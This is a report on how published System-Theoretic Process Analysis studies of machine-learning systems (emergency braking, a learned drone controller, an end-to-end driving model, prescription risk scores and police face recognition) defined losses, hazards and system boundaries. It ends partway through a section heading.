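# How published STPA studies of machine-learning systems defined losses and hazards

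## How STPA defines a loss, a hazard and a system boundary

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method, which engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson built the theory behind STPA and developed the method with John Thomas. It is most widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, and in recent years researchers have also applied it to systems that contain machine learning, meaning software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The definitions below come from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018).

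An STPA analyst starts with losses, the outcomes that people refuse to accept, and works backwards to hazards, the system states that could lead to them. Every later result traces back to the list of losses, so the analysis will not find the ways a loss could happen if nobody wrote it down, and a badly worded hazard will misdirect the search.

### Accidents as failures of control

Older methods of hazard analysis treat an accident as a chain of component failures, each setting off the next, and try to make each failure less likely. Leveson objects that many modern accidents involve no broken part. One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs, sensors and software all worked as built. The software had to shut down the descent engines at the moment of landing, which sensors on the legs were meant to detect. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers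 expected these signals, but nobody accounted for them in the software requirements, and the software cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up.

STPA is a tool based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Leveson proposed to replace models that explain accidents as chains of failures. STAMP treats safety as a control problem, in which a system stays safe as long as something keeps its behaviour within certain constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor or a minimum distance between aircraft. The basic unit is a feedback loop, in which a controller sends control actions to the process beneath it and receives feedback. The controller may be a person, a program or a management team. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its internal picture of the state of the process. If the process model is wrong, the controller can choose the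 wrong action even when it is working correctly.

STPA's advantage over older techniques is less settled than the handbook suggests. Leveson and Thomas report there that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios the older techniques found, and others. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, is more cautious about the process industry, where most firms use HAZOP (a hazard and operability study, in which a team looks for deviations from the intended operating conditions). She finds very few scientific comparisons in that industry and relies mainly on one from a fertiliser plant. The HAZOP team generated 436 actions but missed a flaw in the handling of a gas valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size found the flaw without knowing about the fire. The comparison covered only one plant, and it concerned valves,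 automation and operators, not machine-learning software.

### The four steps, on one aircraft

The handbook uses one example, an aircraft and its wheel brakes, throughout the method. Step one defines the purpose of the analysis, which consists of the losses, hazards and constraints, along with the system boundary. In the example, the loss is death or injury. One hazard that can lead to it is the aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. Leveson and Thomas divide this into narrower hazards, such as the aircraft slowing down too little on landing. Reversing this narrower hazard gives a safety constraint that the aircraft must begin to slow within a set number of seconds after touchdown, and at no less than a set rate. Both figures stay blank until the designers know enough to fill them in.

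In step two the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram with the most authority at the top and the physical process at the bottom. For example, the flight crew sits above a computer that controls the brakes, and the computer sits above the brakes themselves. Commands go down the diagram, and feedback, such as wheel speed and the weight on the wheels, goes up. A command arrow means only that a channel for the command exists, and Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that the command will be obeyed.

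In step three, the analyst identifies the circumstances in which each command would lead to a hazard. A command in such circumstances is an unsafe control action, and there are four types.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for the brake command |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The crew has armed the automatic brake, but it sends no command as the aircraft rolls down the runway after landing |
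| The controller gives the command when it causes a hazard | The automatic brake engages during a normal takeoff |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The brake command comes too many seconds after touchdown |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories of unsafe control action provably complete. Braking too weakly or unevenly falls under the category of commands that cause a hazard when given. Each entry also needs to state its context, such as "during a normal takeoff", because engineers would never have designed in a brake command that was always dangerous.

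In step four, analysts identify loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen. For example, an aircraft might land on a wet runway and its wheels might skim over the water without spinning up. The brake computer uses wheel speed to detect landing, so its process model still has the aircraft in the air and it sends no brake command. The aircraft slows too little and runs towards any obstacle at the end of the runway. The handbook describes a similar accident on a very wet runway, in which the software kept the pilots from using reverse thrust because the wheels had given no sign of landing, and the aircraft ran off the end into a small hill.

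### Losses, and the line around the system

Leveson and Thomas define a loss as involving something of value to stakeholders, and any outcome that a stakeholder finds unacceptable can count as one. They suggest listing the stakeholders, asking what each of them values, and restating each value as a loss, so that human life becomes loss of life and a working fleet becomes loss of aircraft. Management, regulators or customers may make the final decision about which losses to include. The list should not mention particular components or causes, such as "brake failure" or "human error", and the analyst should record any loss that the stakeholders decide to leave out.

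STPA losses can include more than the word "safety" suggests. Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, uses the example of a pump with which hospital patients give themselves painkillers. The losses are death or serious injury, pain that the pump fails to relieve, the leak of patient or hospital information, and financial or reputational damage to the hospital. The hazards include an overdose and an underdose, and guarding against one makes the other more likely. The same tutorial lists "plant is shut down" as a hazard for a nuclear power station because a shutdown stops electricity generation, although a shutdown is desirable when radioactive material is about to escape. What counts as a hazard therefore depends on the listed losses, and a longer list can bring in hazards that conflict. Leveson and Thomas allow stakeholders to rank the losses, which helps an analyst choose between conflicting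 hazards, but the method does not supply the ranking.

Hazards have a narrower range than losses because of the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas treat a system as an abstraction that the analyst makes, and for engineering purposes they advise drawing its boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control. In their example of a nuclear power station, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the release, how near people live and the wind. The engineers can control the release, but they can't control the wind and may have no say over where the nearby city is. The release is therefore the hazard, while the wind and the city belong to the environment. Thomas also defines a hazard as "something we can control in the design".

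The boundary therefore depends on who does the analysis. In an exercise about a fictional chemical company, Thomas draws it around a single plant, assuming the analysts can get information about that plant and fix problems in it. The corporate manager, the sales department and the town are outside it. An analyst working for the whole corporation would have reason to draw a wider boundary. The controlled process doesn't have to be physical. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (J3307, 2025) mentions Google Maps, where the controlled process is a virtual map.

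With machine learning, there are more places to draw the system boundary. It could enclose the trained model alone, the product around the model, or the product together with the people who use it and the organisation that oversees them. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a handbook chapter that applies Leveson's ideas to AI, favours the widest boundary. It argues that technical choices about the model cannot ensure safety by themselves, so the analysis has to include the context of use, the people affected and the surrounding institutions. This advice is a little hard to reconcile with a boundary based on control, because the firm that trains a model often has little control over the hospital or police force that buys it.

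### Three tests for a hazard

Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that, together with worst-case conditions in the environment, will lead to a loss. They give three tests for whether something is a hazard.

In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system. A hydraulic leak or a distracted operator is a possible cause of a hazard, and a strong wind is part of the environment, so none of these is a hazard. Defining hazards this way helps analysts find causes other than component failure. If the hazard on the runway had been defined as "brake failure", the analyst would have looked for worn pads and leaking pipes and might have missed the case of the wet runway, where the brakes were working.

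A hazard leads to a loss in some worst-case environment, but not necessarily every time. If a chemical plant releases a toxic cloud while the wind is blowing away from everyone, the release is still a hazard, because on another day the wind could blow towards the town. STPA therefore does not require estimates of how likely the worst case is. Analysts can use it where nobody has trustworthy probabilities, but they end up with a long list of things to prevent.

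A hazard is a state to prevent, so it can't be one that the system must be in to do its job. "Aircraft in flight" passes the other two tests, since it is a state of the whole system and can lead to a loss, but it fails this one because an aircraft must fly to be useful. The test assumes that everyone knows what the system is for, which is hard to claim for an AI assistant with no fixed task.

The wording of a hazard should also name the system, the dangerous condition and the losses it leads to, as in "aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight". It should not contain the word "unsafe", because the hazard is meant to define what unsafe means. More than about seven to ten hazards usually means that the analyst has gone into detail too early. Most constraints can then be written by inverting a hazard. Some add what must happen if prevention fails. For example, if two aircraft do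 come too close, this must be detected and a collision prevented. At this stage a constraint should not specify the device that will do this, since naming a collision-avoidance system would rule out better designs.

### Component failures passed off as hazards

Engineers trained on methods that start from component failures have long tended to confuse a hazard with its cause. Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, gives a clear example. He uploaded the handbook to the chatbot and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. The first reply listed as a hazard a malfunction of the thermal control system that would leave parts of the satellite too hot or too cold. Thomas asked again, this time telling the chatbot to follow the STPA syntax and treat the satellite as the system. One hazard in the new list named the satellite first but still described a component failure: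 the satellite's onboard processing unit fails to execute command and control operations correctly.

Thomas compared these with hazards that human practitioners had written in earlier analyses, including that the satellite enters an unstable or unrecoverable orbit or flight path, that it exposes people or sensitive equipment to radiated, toxic or energetic emissions, and that it cannot collect or return the data its mission requires. Each describes the whole satellite and leaves the cause open. A thermal malfunction could put a satellite into an unrecoverable orbit, but so could a correct command sent at the wrong moment or a wrong figure in the ground crew's records. An analyst who starts from the orbit can find all of these causes in steps three and four, while one who starts from the thermal system will find only thermal causes.

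The chatbot needed 22 rounds of correction over about two hours to produce two acceptable hazards. Thomas estimates that a motivated beginner needs 20 to 30 minutes of learning, 10 to 20 minutes of work and one to three rounds of review. This is weak and dated evidence about language models, because it comes from one chat with a 2024 model, using plain prompts about one generic satellite. The human figures come from Thomas's general experience of teaching STPA, not from a trial. He expected the software to improve. He also worried that most of the wrong hazards would have looked reasonable to a reader without STPA training, and that concern is less dated.

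### Where machine learning strains the method

According to Leveson, software causes harm by doing what its developers intended when that turns out to be unsafe in the surrounding system, rather than by failing as a valve does. She traces most software-related losses to mistakes in the requirements. STPA therefore works well for ordinary software, because an analyst can compare the written requirement with the safety constraint and see where they differ.

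Nobody has written a requirement for much of what a learned system does. In a lecture on machine learning for safety engineers, Dietterich (2025) contrasts traditional safety engineering with machine learning. Safety engineers first define the conditions in which the system will operate, divide them into scenarios and analyse the hazards of each. Machine learning traditionally begins by gathering data from as many sources as possible, much of it collected for other purposes. The system's behaviour is whatever the training produced. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the 2022 handbook chapter repeats Leveson's remark that the worst safety problems arise when nobody understands what the software should do, or even what it should not do.

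The process model is the other difficulty, because a neural network has no labelled place where an engineer can look it up. In conventional software it may sit in variables. A brake computer, for example, holds a value that stands for "landed" or "not landed", and a loss scenario can describe how that value came to be wrong. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), which analyses a drone that learned to fly by trial and error, explains that the control logic is spread across the whole network, so an analyst can hardly isolate the decision behind one control action. Examining every combination of state and action is computationally infeasible. The study instead disturbs the drone's sensors and surroundings and looks for correlations between the disturbances and unsafe behaviour. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) adds that the root cause of a failure may lie in the model's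 architecture, training or data collection, none of which an analyst can fully diagnose by watching the system in operation. On that view, the control structure has to include the development process.

STPA has always dealt with controllers whose insides nobody can read, namely people. Leveson and Thomas put pilots and managers into their diagrams without any executable model of them, and they treat a pilot's beliefs as a process model like any other. But people can explain themselves. Leveson's account of the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, depends on the operators' beliefs that the alarms were normal during a restart and that the reactor was starting up too slowly. Analysts can reconstruct such beliefs by interviewing operators and reading their instructions and training, but with a neural network they mostly have to rely on its behaviour.

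The opacity of machine-learning systems most affects steps three and four of STPA, where the analyst has to say which actions are unsafe and why a controller would take them. Step one defines hazards without reference to their causes. A drone that comes too close to a tree is in the same hazardous state whether a neural network or a written rule steered it there, and Senczyszyn and colleagues leave this step unchanged. Changes to step one come instead from the kinds of harm that learned systems cause, which aviation seldom had to list. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a guide to using STPA on machine-learning systems, starts from the observation that many of their harms go beyond the deaths, property damage and environmental damage for which engineers first developed the method.

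### Which studies count

Research that combines STPA with machine learning either analyzes a system that is wholly or partly learned, or uses a language model to write the analysis of something else. Only the first kind is relevant to defining the losses and hazards of a learned system.

This report covers STPA of machine-learning systems and excludes studies that only use a language model to carry out STPA of other systems. Two 2023 works on automatic emergency braking for cars show how easily these two kinds of study can be confused. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* is included because the brake in one of its case studies is itself the product of machine learning. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is excluded because it tests ChatGPT as an analyst, on an emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. It concludes that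 ChatGPT may be inadequate without human intervention but may outperform human experts with careful set-up. The same rule excludes Thomas's satellite study and *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), in which a language model helps to analyse a water heater. It also excludes the software in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which reports that language models complete STPA tasks with a high degree of accuracy, a much more favourable result than Thomas's.

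In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a language model supports the analyst, but the paper still counts as a study of a machine-learning system because the system under analysis is also built on machine learning. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also counts because it applies STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general models.

The rule concerns a study's subject, not its quality, so a study can satisfy the rule and still be poor. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) audited a government project that had spent years applying STPA to an important information system. They scored it against J3307, which sets out the activities and documents required for each step. Of 70 items, 57 scored zero. The team was able and used STPA's vocabulary throughout, but it had no formal training in the method and no experienced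 facilitator, and it had skipped most of the required work. Published studies may also use the vocabulary without following the method, though J3307 is an awkward standard for judging older ones because it appeared only in March 2025. Thomas and Young make the same allowance for the project they audited.

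## Learned perception and control in autonomous machines

In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a team led by Yi Qi surveyed earlier attempts to apply STPA to learning-enabled systems, which have at least one component produced by machine learning. The team narrowed 144 papers to 59 and then to 31, and compared those 31 on five points: the property the analysts wanted to protect, the system they examined, their changes to STPA, the STPA variant they used, and the processes they modelled.

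The survey's text puts 13 of the 31 papers under autonomous vehicles, but its table marks only 11. The other two deal with a crane and an underwater vehicle. Under either count, only two papers modelled the development of the learned component as well as its operation, and the rest began with the product already in use. None looked inside the component, which was nearly always a single box in the diagram.

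An analyst working from such a diagram can find that a car braked too late. The analyst cannot tell whether the car's network missed a pedestrian because its design loses small shapes or because its training images never included people with umbrellas, even though these faults need different repairs.

These figures describe practice in 2023, and the later surveys cover related subjects without updating them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) is about harm caused by cars in which nothing has broken, and the work it reviews includes an STPA-based approach to writing safety requirements for learned perception. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins (2025) found little work that connects requirements for a whole system with requirements for the learned component inside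 it. In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) still complained that engineers mostly apply STPA to the period after deployment and treat a deep-learning model as a single unit, without analysing its internal parts. They had a new method to promote, and they overstated the case by extending the complaint to all current methods. The second half of the 2023 survey paper, which they cite, proposes a method that does analyse those parts.

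### Emergency braking without a list of hazards

Qi's team tried that method, DeepSTPA, on automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when a collision is close. In their version, a deep reinforcement-learning agent decides when to brake. The agent learns by trial and error, gradually shifting towards actions that earn more numerical reward, so nobody writes a rule about how many metres before an obstacle the car must brake. A neural network holds the resulting policy, which maps what the agent observes to what it does.

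*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* starts from three "mishaps", which the handbook calls losses: damage to the vehicle, damage to surrounding assets, and human injury. It does not list system hazards separately, so there is no stated intermediate step between a bad brake command and a collision. This makes it harder to write a useful constraint. Designers have far more control over the distance to whatever is ahead than over who is on the road. They can also measure that distance before anyone gets hurt, whereas they can detect a violation of a constraint against injury only after the injury has happened.

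*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022), an earlier study of the same function and one of the 31 papers in the survey, has the missing step. Its losses include death or injury in a collision and damage to the vehicle or property. Its hazards describe the car's state, such as an inappropriate speed or an unsafe headway, or gap, between the car and the object that matters most for braking. Inverting the headway hazard gives the constraint that the car must always keep a safe distance from that object. The words "unsafe" and "inappropriate" go against the handbook's advice, but once someone supplies a figure for the distance, a monitor in the car can compare it with the measured gap. The study defined its hazards for this kind of monitoring.

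DeepSTPA's own contribution comes after the losses are defined. It adds control loops for the whole machine-learning lifecycle, the data-driven process that produces the model, to the usual loop in which the agent controls the car. STPA's terms apply to these added loops with little change. In a development loop, the controllers are people and their tools, the controlled process is a data set or a model in training, and the feedback is information such as a test result. Stopping data collection too soon is then the same type of unsafe control action as releasing a brake too soon, and the analyst can ask the same four questions about both.

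DeepSTPA also describes the function of each layer in the neural network, so that analysts can look for a more specific cause than "the model was wrong". A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. How much the description helps depends on how well the layers' functions are understood. Engineers choose the architecture, so they may know that one layer scans for local patterns and another combines the results into a decision, but the patterns themselves come from training. A diagram of the layers therefore shows what the designers intended each layer to do, and analysts still have to test a layer to find out what it learned.

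The paper offers little evidence that DeepSTPA finds more than plain STPA. It gives five example unsafe control actions and says that plain STPA easily finds the third. It then compares the qualities of the two methods in a table, without counting the unsafe control actions or loss scenarios that either finds. The other four examples are not a fair measure of the two methods, because the team chose them to illustrate its own method and also carried out the comparison. The case does show that analysts who include data collection and training in the control structure will ask about them, which they probably wouldn't do otherwise. The extra questions also take time, because analysts must check every added control action against the four types of unsafe control action, and a development process contains many decisions.

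### A drone that learned to fly

Senczyszyn and colleagues studied the same kind of controller in 2026, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but they tested its behaviour without examining the network's internals. (Their RL-STPA is different from STPA-RL, a 2024 method by Chang, Kwon and Kwon that uses reinforcement learning to find loss scenarios in other systems.) The system Senczyszyn's team studied is a simulated four-rotor drone that launches from a pad, crosses open air, flies between trees in a forest and delivers a package to a target. It navigates by laser ranging, satellite positioning and motion sensors. The operating requirements limit its speed to 15 metres per second and require it to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver the package within half a metre of the target.

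The study's step one reads as follows, in its own wording:

| Losses | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Death or injury of a person | Drone violates minimum separation from obstacles (environmental or other aircraft) |
| Property damage | Drone fails to reach target destination |
| Drone is damaged or destroyed | Drone fails to recover from excessive maneuver |
| Loss of mission objective | |

Entries in the same row of the table do not correspond to one another. Under the study's method, analysts should link each hazard to the losses it leads to, but the published list omits these links. The separation hazard is good by the handbook's tests because it describes the whole drone, leaves the cause open and specifies a distance. The missed destination is weaker because it nearly repeats the loss of the mission objective. People appear among the losses but in none of the hazards, so the hazards cover a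 walker under the landing drone only if "obstacles" includes people. Both constraints come from the separation hazard. The drone must keep its 0.25-metre separation, and if it fails to, something must detect this and prevent a collision. The paper gives no constraints for the other two hazards.

Senczyszyn and colleagues could leave step one of STPA unchanged because none of their hazards depends on what happens inside the network. The difficulty begins in step two, when the analyst draws the control structure. A single network maps the sensor readings directly to the drone's movements, so there is no separate navigator or obstacle-avoider to include.

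Their answer is to divide the mission instead of the controller. Analysts can split it by phases in time, by grouping situations in which the network's internal activity looks similar, or by asking people who know the task. For the drone they used the phases of successful flights and arrived at three subtasks: take-off and flight to the forest, avoiding obstacles, and descent and landing. The network still trains on the whole mission, so that it can learn strategies that span the phases. The analysts then evaluate each subtask in isolation, with its own scoring rule. For obstacle avoidance the rule is a penalty on coming too close:

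penalty = −5 × (minimum separation − measured distance) ÷ minimum separation

The penalty is zero when the drone is exactly at the minimum separation and reaches five points when it touches the obstacle.

In step three, "obstacle avoidance" takes the place of a command. The agent's four unsafe control actions are failing to avoid a critical obstacle, taking avoiding action when nothing is there, avoiding too late, and avoiding with too little force. The second could leave the drone unable to recover from an excessive manoeuvre, and the other three violate the separation. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that "unsafe agent actions" might be a better name. An ordinary STPA would examine individual commands, such as an order to a motor, but this one examines a whole stretch of behaviour that an observer has labelled. Two observers might disagree about when avoidance began, and therefore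 about whether it came too late.

Experiments replace most of step four of STPA. The method calls for testing the drone under a systematic grid of disturbances, including sensors that are noisy, partly blocked or delayed by up to five frames, lagging motors, fog, moving obstacles and wind of up to 40 miles per hour. The published results cover only wind and the arrangement of the trees. After 20 million training steps, the agent got past the obstacle every time in still air and in wind of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. In still air, replacing the single tree with a cluster of three cut the success rate to 90%. The study attributes the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong.

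Senczyszyn and colleagues drew too generous a conclusion from these figures. They judged the agent safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second, as long as the obstacles do not vary in size, although it had failed 5% of the time at that wind speed. Even in the easiest condition, with one tree and no wind, the drone came closer to the tree than its minimum separation. The study notes this and adds that it did not lead to a loss. But under the study's own step one, the drone had entered a hazardous state and broken its constraint, and in a worse environment the same path might have ended in a crash. The success rate counts flights that reached the other side, so it measures whether losses occurred, whereas the purpose of listing hazards is to catch trouble before a loss.

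The study also reports only 20 flights for the baseline and 20 for each condition whose flight paths it plots. Even if all 20 flights succeed, the result is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. RL-STPA is meant to estimate how likely each loss scenario is, which ordinary STPA does not attempt, and 20 simulated flights are too few for that. More flights would be easy to run in a simulator, so this is a weakness of the demonstration more than of the method.

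To feed the findings back into training, the team added training stages at each wind level, with three million steps per stage, and changed the reward so that the agent loses points for coming too close to an obstacle. This reward change is the most distinctive part of the method because it builds the hazard from step one into the training signal. The paper gives no results for the retrained agent, so it is still unknown whether the changes work. The team acknowledges that the tests may miss rare cases and that a real forest may cause failures that the simulator cannot produce.

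Engineers who can't rule out unexpected behaviour in a neural network sometimes add a safeguard such as run-time assurance, in which a second mechanism monitors the network's output during operation and intervenes when that output would break a safety limit. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applied STPA to a controller of this kind. The arrangement suits STPA because the safeguard usually follows explicit rules, so an analyst can examine its process model and decisions in the ordinary way. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that such a safeguard works against hazards its designers knew about but struggles with behaviour they did not foresee. Similar policies can also advise on treatment, as in the insulin-dosing case in *From Silos to Systems*, where overriding the output may be a clinician's job.

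### From a missed object to a dangerous distance

A learned object detector raises a different problem for STPA because it does not issue commands. It takes a camera image and returns boxes around the objects it recognises, usually with a label and a confidence score for each. In a control structure, this output is feedback to the controller that decides when to brake. A missed pedestrian therefore appears in step four of the handbook's method, as a reason why the braking controller had the wrong process model. The hazard is the resulting state of the car.

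*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) quantifies one such chain, though it is not an STPA study. A car approaches another car that has stopped. The detector passes its results to a tracker, a program that remembers earlier detections, and the tracker loses the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses. By the study's calculation, five more misses then lead to a crash. In STPA's terms, the stopped car stays in the process model for the first eight misses. At the ninth, the process model shows a clear road, and the controller gives no brake command. The hazard then occurs when the moving car is closer to the obstacle than its speed allows, and the loss follows a few frames later if nothing else intervenes.

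The study counts any missed object within a defined region of interest as a hazardous misperception, which is an earlier threshold than STPA would set. This threshold is reasonable for a monitor that should raise the alarm early, but it would be too broad as a definition of the hazard because it would treat one dropped frame, which the tracker compensates for, the same as 14 in a row.

The chain also helps determine what to require of the detector. If the detector missed the car at random in one frame out of ten, the chance of it missing the car in nine particular consecutive frames would be about one in a billion. But misses are unlikely to be independent, because consecutive frames show almost the same scene, and the glare or odd angle that hid the car in one frame will probably hide it in the next. Engineers can therefore learn little about this hazard from the average detection rate and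 more from the length of runs of misses, which they would be unlikely to measure without first working through what the tracker and the brakes do.

ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), gives developers of automated vehicles a standard vocabulary for the causes of hazards. It covers harm from performance limits and misuse rather than faults. PlusAI (2026), a developer of automated-driving software, uses the standard to divide every STPA loss scenario into three parts. A functional insufficiency is the underlying limitation in the algorithm or its process model. A triggering condition is the real-world event that exposes it, such as unusual weather or lighting or a strange object. The functional scenario is the situation in which the two meet. The company stresses that the process model may be wrong about the road even when the sensors work perfectly.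 PlusAI is describing its own procedure, and its account is no reason to think that the procedure finds more scenarios. The division does help with learned components, because a developer can retrain to reduce an insufficiency and can restrict where the vehicle drives to avoid a triggering condition, while a scenario that only records that the detector missed the object suggests neither remedy.

### A driving model opened up, stage by stage

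Kou and colleagues carried out a full STPA that covers missed objects, though the object detector is only one part of the learned driving system they analysed. The system is an end-to-end model, trained as a whole to turn sensor input into steering, acceleration and braking. It drives a car on the highway at Level 3, where the car handles the driving under set conditions and the person in the driver's seat must take over when asked. The study lists four losses: bodily injury to anyone in the car or on the road, damage to the car, traffic violations and disruption, and erosion of user trust. It includes traffic violations because they can precede severe accidents and bring legal liability, and trust because losing it slows adoption and may lead people to misuse the system.

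Unlike DeepSTPA, this study states its hazards separately and says which losses each one leads to.

| Hazard, at the level of the vehicle | Losses it can lead to |
|---|---|
| Fails to keep the correct lane position | All four |
| Does not keep a safe distance to other road users | Injury, damage, trust |
| Follows an unreasonable trajectory | Violations and disruption, trust |
| Operates outside the conditions it was designed for | All four |
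| Responds wrongly to traffic signals | All four |
| Does not hand over control safely when the system degrades | Injury, damage, trust |

Most of these pass the handbook's tests, since they describe the whole vehicle without blaming a component. The unreasonable trajectory is the exception, because "unreasonable", like "unsafe", leaves the reader to guess what counts. Oddly, such a trajectory is linked to a loss of the user's trust but not to injury. The list also seems to be reused. Kou and colleagues introduce it as the hazards of an urban system, although their case is a highway, where traffic signals are rare.

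The control structure then covers five stages: gathering information about the roads and situations the model must handle, preparing data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage the analysts look for the usual four types of unsafe control action. The missed object comes under training, where the control action is training the perception module. This action is unsafe because the module does not detect small obstacles on the road, such as debris or fallen cargo, well enough. Kou and colleagues link this to two of the vehicle's hazards, lane position and safe distance, and trace it to three causes: too few examples of small obstacles in the training data, poor labelling of small targets in high-speed scenes, and a network design that is bad at picking out small moving things. The two resulting requirements are that developers build a dedicated data set with labelling standards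 for small obstacles, and that they change the network so that it examines the image at several scales.

The study clearly connects detection errors to their repair, and a study of the car in operation alone would have had trouble reaching the labelling standards. It is less clear about how detection errors lead to the two hazards, because it doesn't describe how the car gets into them. A car that sees a crate too late may, for example, swerve out of its lane or brake so hard that the vehicle behind gets too close. Hitting the crate, the most obvious outcome, fits neither hazard, because the distance hazard mentions only other road users, even though the listed losses include damage from collisions with static obstacles. Adding obstacles to the distance hazard would close this gap, and the drone study's hazard already covers them.

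The entry is also an odd unsafe control action, because poor detection of debris is a result. In the handbook, an unsafe control action specifies who gave or failed to give which command, and in what context. A stricter version might be that the development team passes the perception module on to verification when its training data contain almost no debris. This version identifies a controller, a decision and a moment at which someone could have decided differently.

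Kou and colleagues claim to have opened the black box, which is true in a limited sense. They chose a modular end-to-end model, which has separate parts for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning, with explicit connections between them. An analyst can diagram these parts and look for problems in what passes between them, such as a prediction that reaches the planner too late, but each part is still a neural network that nobody can interpret. The study doesn't cover end-to-end models built as a single undivided network, which are closer to the drone's policy.

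Their evidence for finding more than plain STPA has the same weakness as DeepSTPA's. The study lists 14 unsafe control actions. Only three belong to deployment, and nine come from the three stages before verification, where they say an ordinary analysis would have difficulty finding them. But they selected the 14 to show how much wider their coverage is, and report no plain STPA for comparison. They also designed three monitors for the car on the road, which track its motion, its perception and its planned path. The system can respond to trouble by asking the driver to take over, limiting its performance, shutting down, or what the study calls functional escalation. They present this as a design and give no test results.

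### Where the hazard gets its name

Other studies of braking for pedestrians define hazards by the detector's errors. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which does not use STPA, builds a safety case (a structured argument that a product is safe enough) for an emergency brake with a learned pedestrian detector. Its two hazards are the "missed pedestrian", in which the system overlooks someone and does not brake, and "ghost braking", in which it brakes for nobody. It rates the first as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. These definitions give the detector's developers two kinds of error to reduce, but they cover less of the danger than a vehicle-level hazard would. For example, they leave out a collision in which the detector finds the pedestrian but the brake responds too slowly.

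Analysts can also define hazards too broadly. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study that uses STPA to look for triggering conditions, criticises most published STPA examples for describing hazards very abstractly, such as an autopilot performing an unsafe driving manoeuvre. A hazard that broad fits almost any accident and does not narrow the search. The study instead uses a single hazard, that the car comes closer to pedestrians than an appropriate minimum distance, and links it to the loss of human life or injury. Missed detections, late braking and a wrong estimate of the pedestrian's speed can all lead to this hazard.

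Constraints need to be worded with the same care. In the 2022 runtime-monitoring study, one constraint requires the brake controller to send a braking signal when the critical object is approaching and the system "detects an imminent collision". A system that never detects the object would satisfy the literal wording of this constraint even if the vehicle crashed, though it would still break the vehicle-level constraint to keep a safe distance. The study partly addresses this by treating detection as one of the braking system's control actions, so that failures to detect can have their own constraint. The 2022 analysis of the run-time assured network takes a more general approach, defining an unsafe control action as a control action or feedback that is unsafe. Analysts can therefore apply the four questions in step three to a detector's output without waiting for step four.

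Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins found that vehicle hazards are rarely translated into numerical requirements for a detector, and none of the STPA studies above does this for perception. Kou and colleagues require better data on small obstacles but do not specify how small the obstacles are, at what distance the car must detect them, or how many consecutive misses it can tolerate. The stopped-car example shows that such a figure could be calculated, given a tracker with a known memory and a braking distance. The figure would hold only for that car, that tracker and the conditions assumed, and would need to be recalculated if any of them changed.

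## Prescription risk scores and police face recognition

In most studies of cars and drones, the main hazard is getting too close to something, such as the vehicle ahead. But people can also be harmed when a doctor refuses to treat their pain, or when police arrest them because they look like someone in a photograph. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023), Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School in California tested whether STPA can identify such social and ethical harms. They kept STPA's four steps, listed social harms among the losses, and analysed two systems modelled on ones in use across the United States. *From Silos to Systems* describes their study as one of only a handful that had applied STPA to AI systems and algorithmic harms.

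### The two systems

A prescription drug monitoring program is a state database of the controlled drugs, such as opioids, that pharmacies dispense to each patient. Every US state has one, and many add a machine-learning risk score that doctors and pharmacists consult before they write or fill certain prescriptions. Jatho and colleagues searched state websites and news releases and confirmed that 27 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) used such a score. Five of the seven largest pharmacy businesses also required one, and many of these jurisdictions and businesses bought it from the same vendor. One such product, NarxCare, gives each patient an overdose risk score from 0 to 999. According to *Exploration of Overdose Risk Score and Postoperative Complications and Health Care Use*, a study of knee-surgery patients, the score reflects doses, overlapping prescriptions,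 and how many clinicians and pharmacies the patient has used.

In the other system, a police investigator submits a photo of an unknown suspect, called a probe photo, and the software searches a database for similar faces. By 2016, more than 3,200 state and local agencies had reported using face recognition. When Jatho and colleagues wrote, the US had no standard guidance on how to use it. Some agencies had a trained team that checked the results, while in others a lone investigator with little or no training ran the searches.

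### Who is inside the boundary

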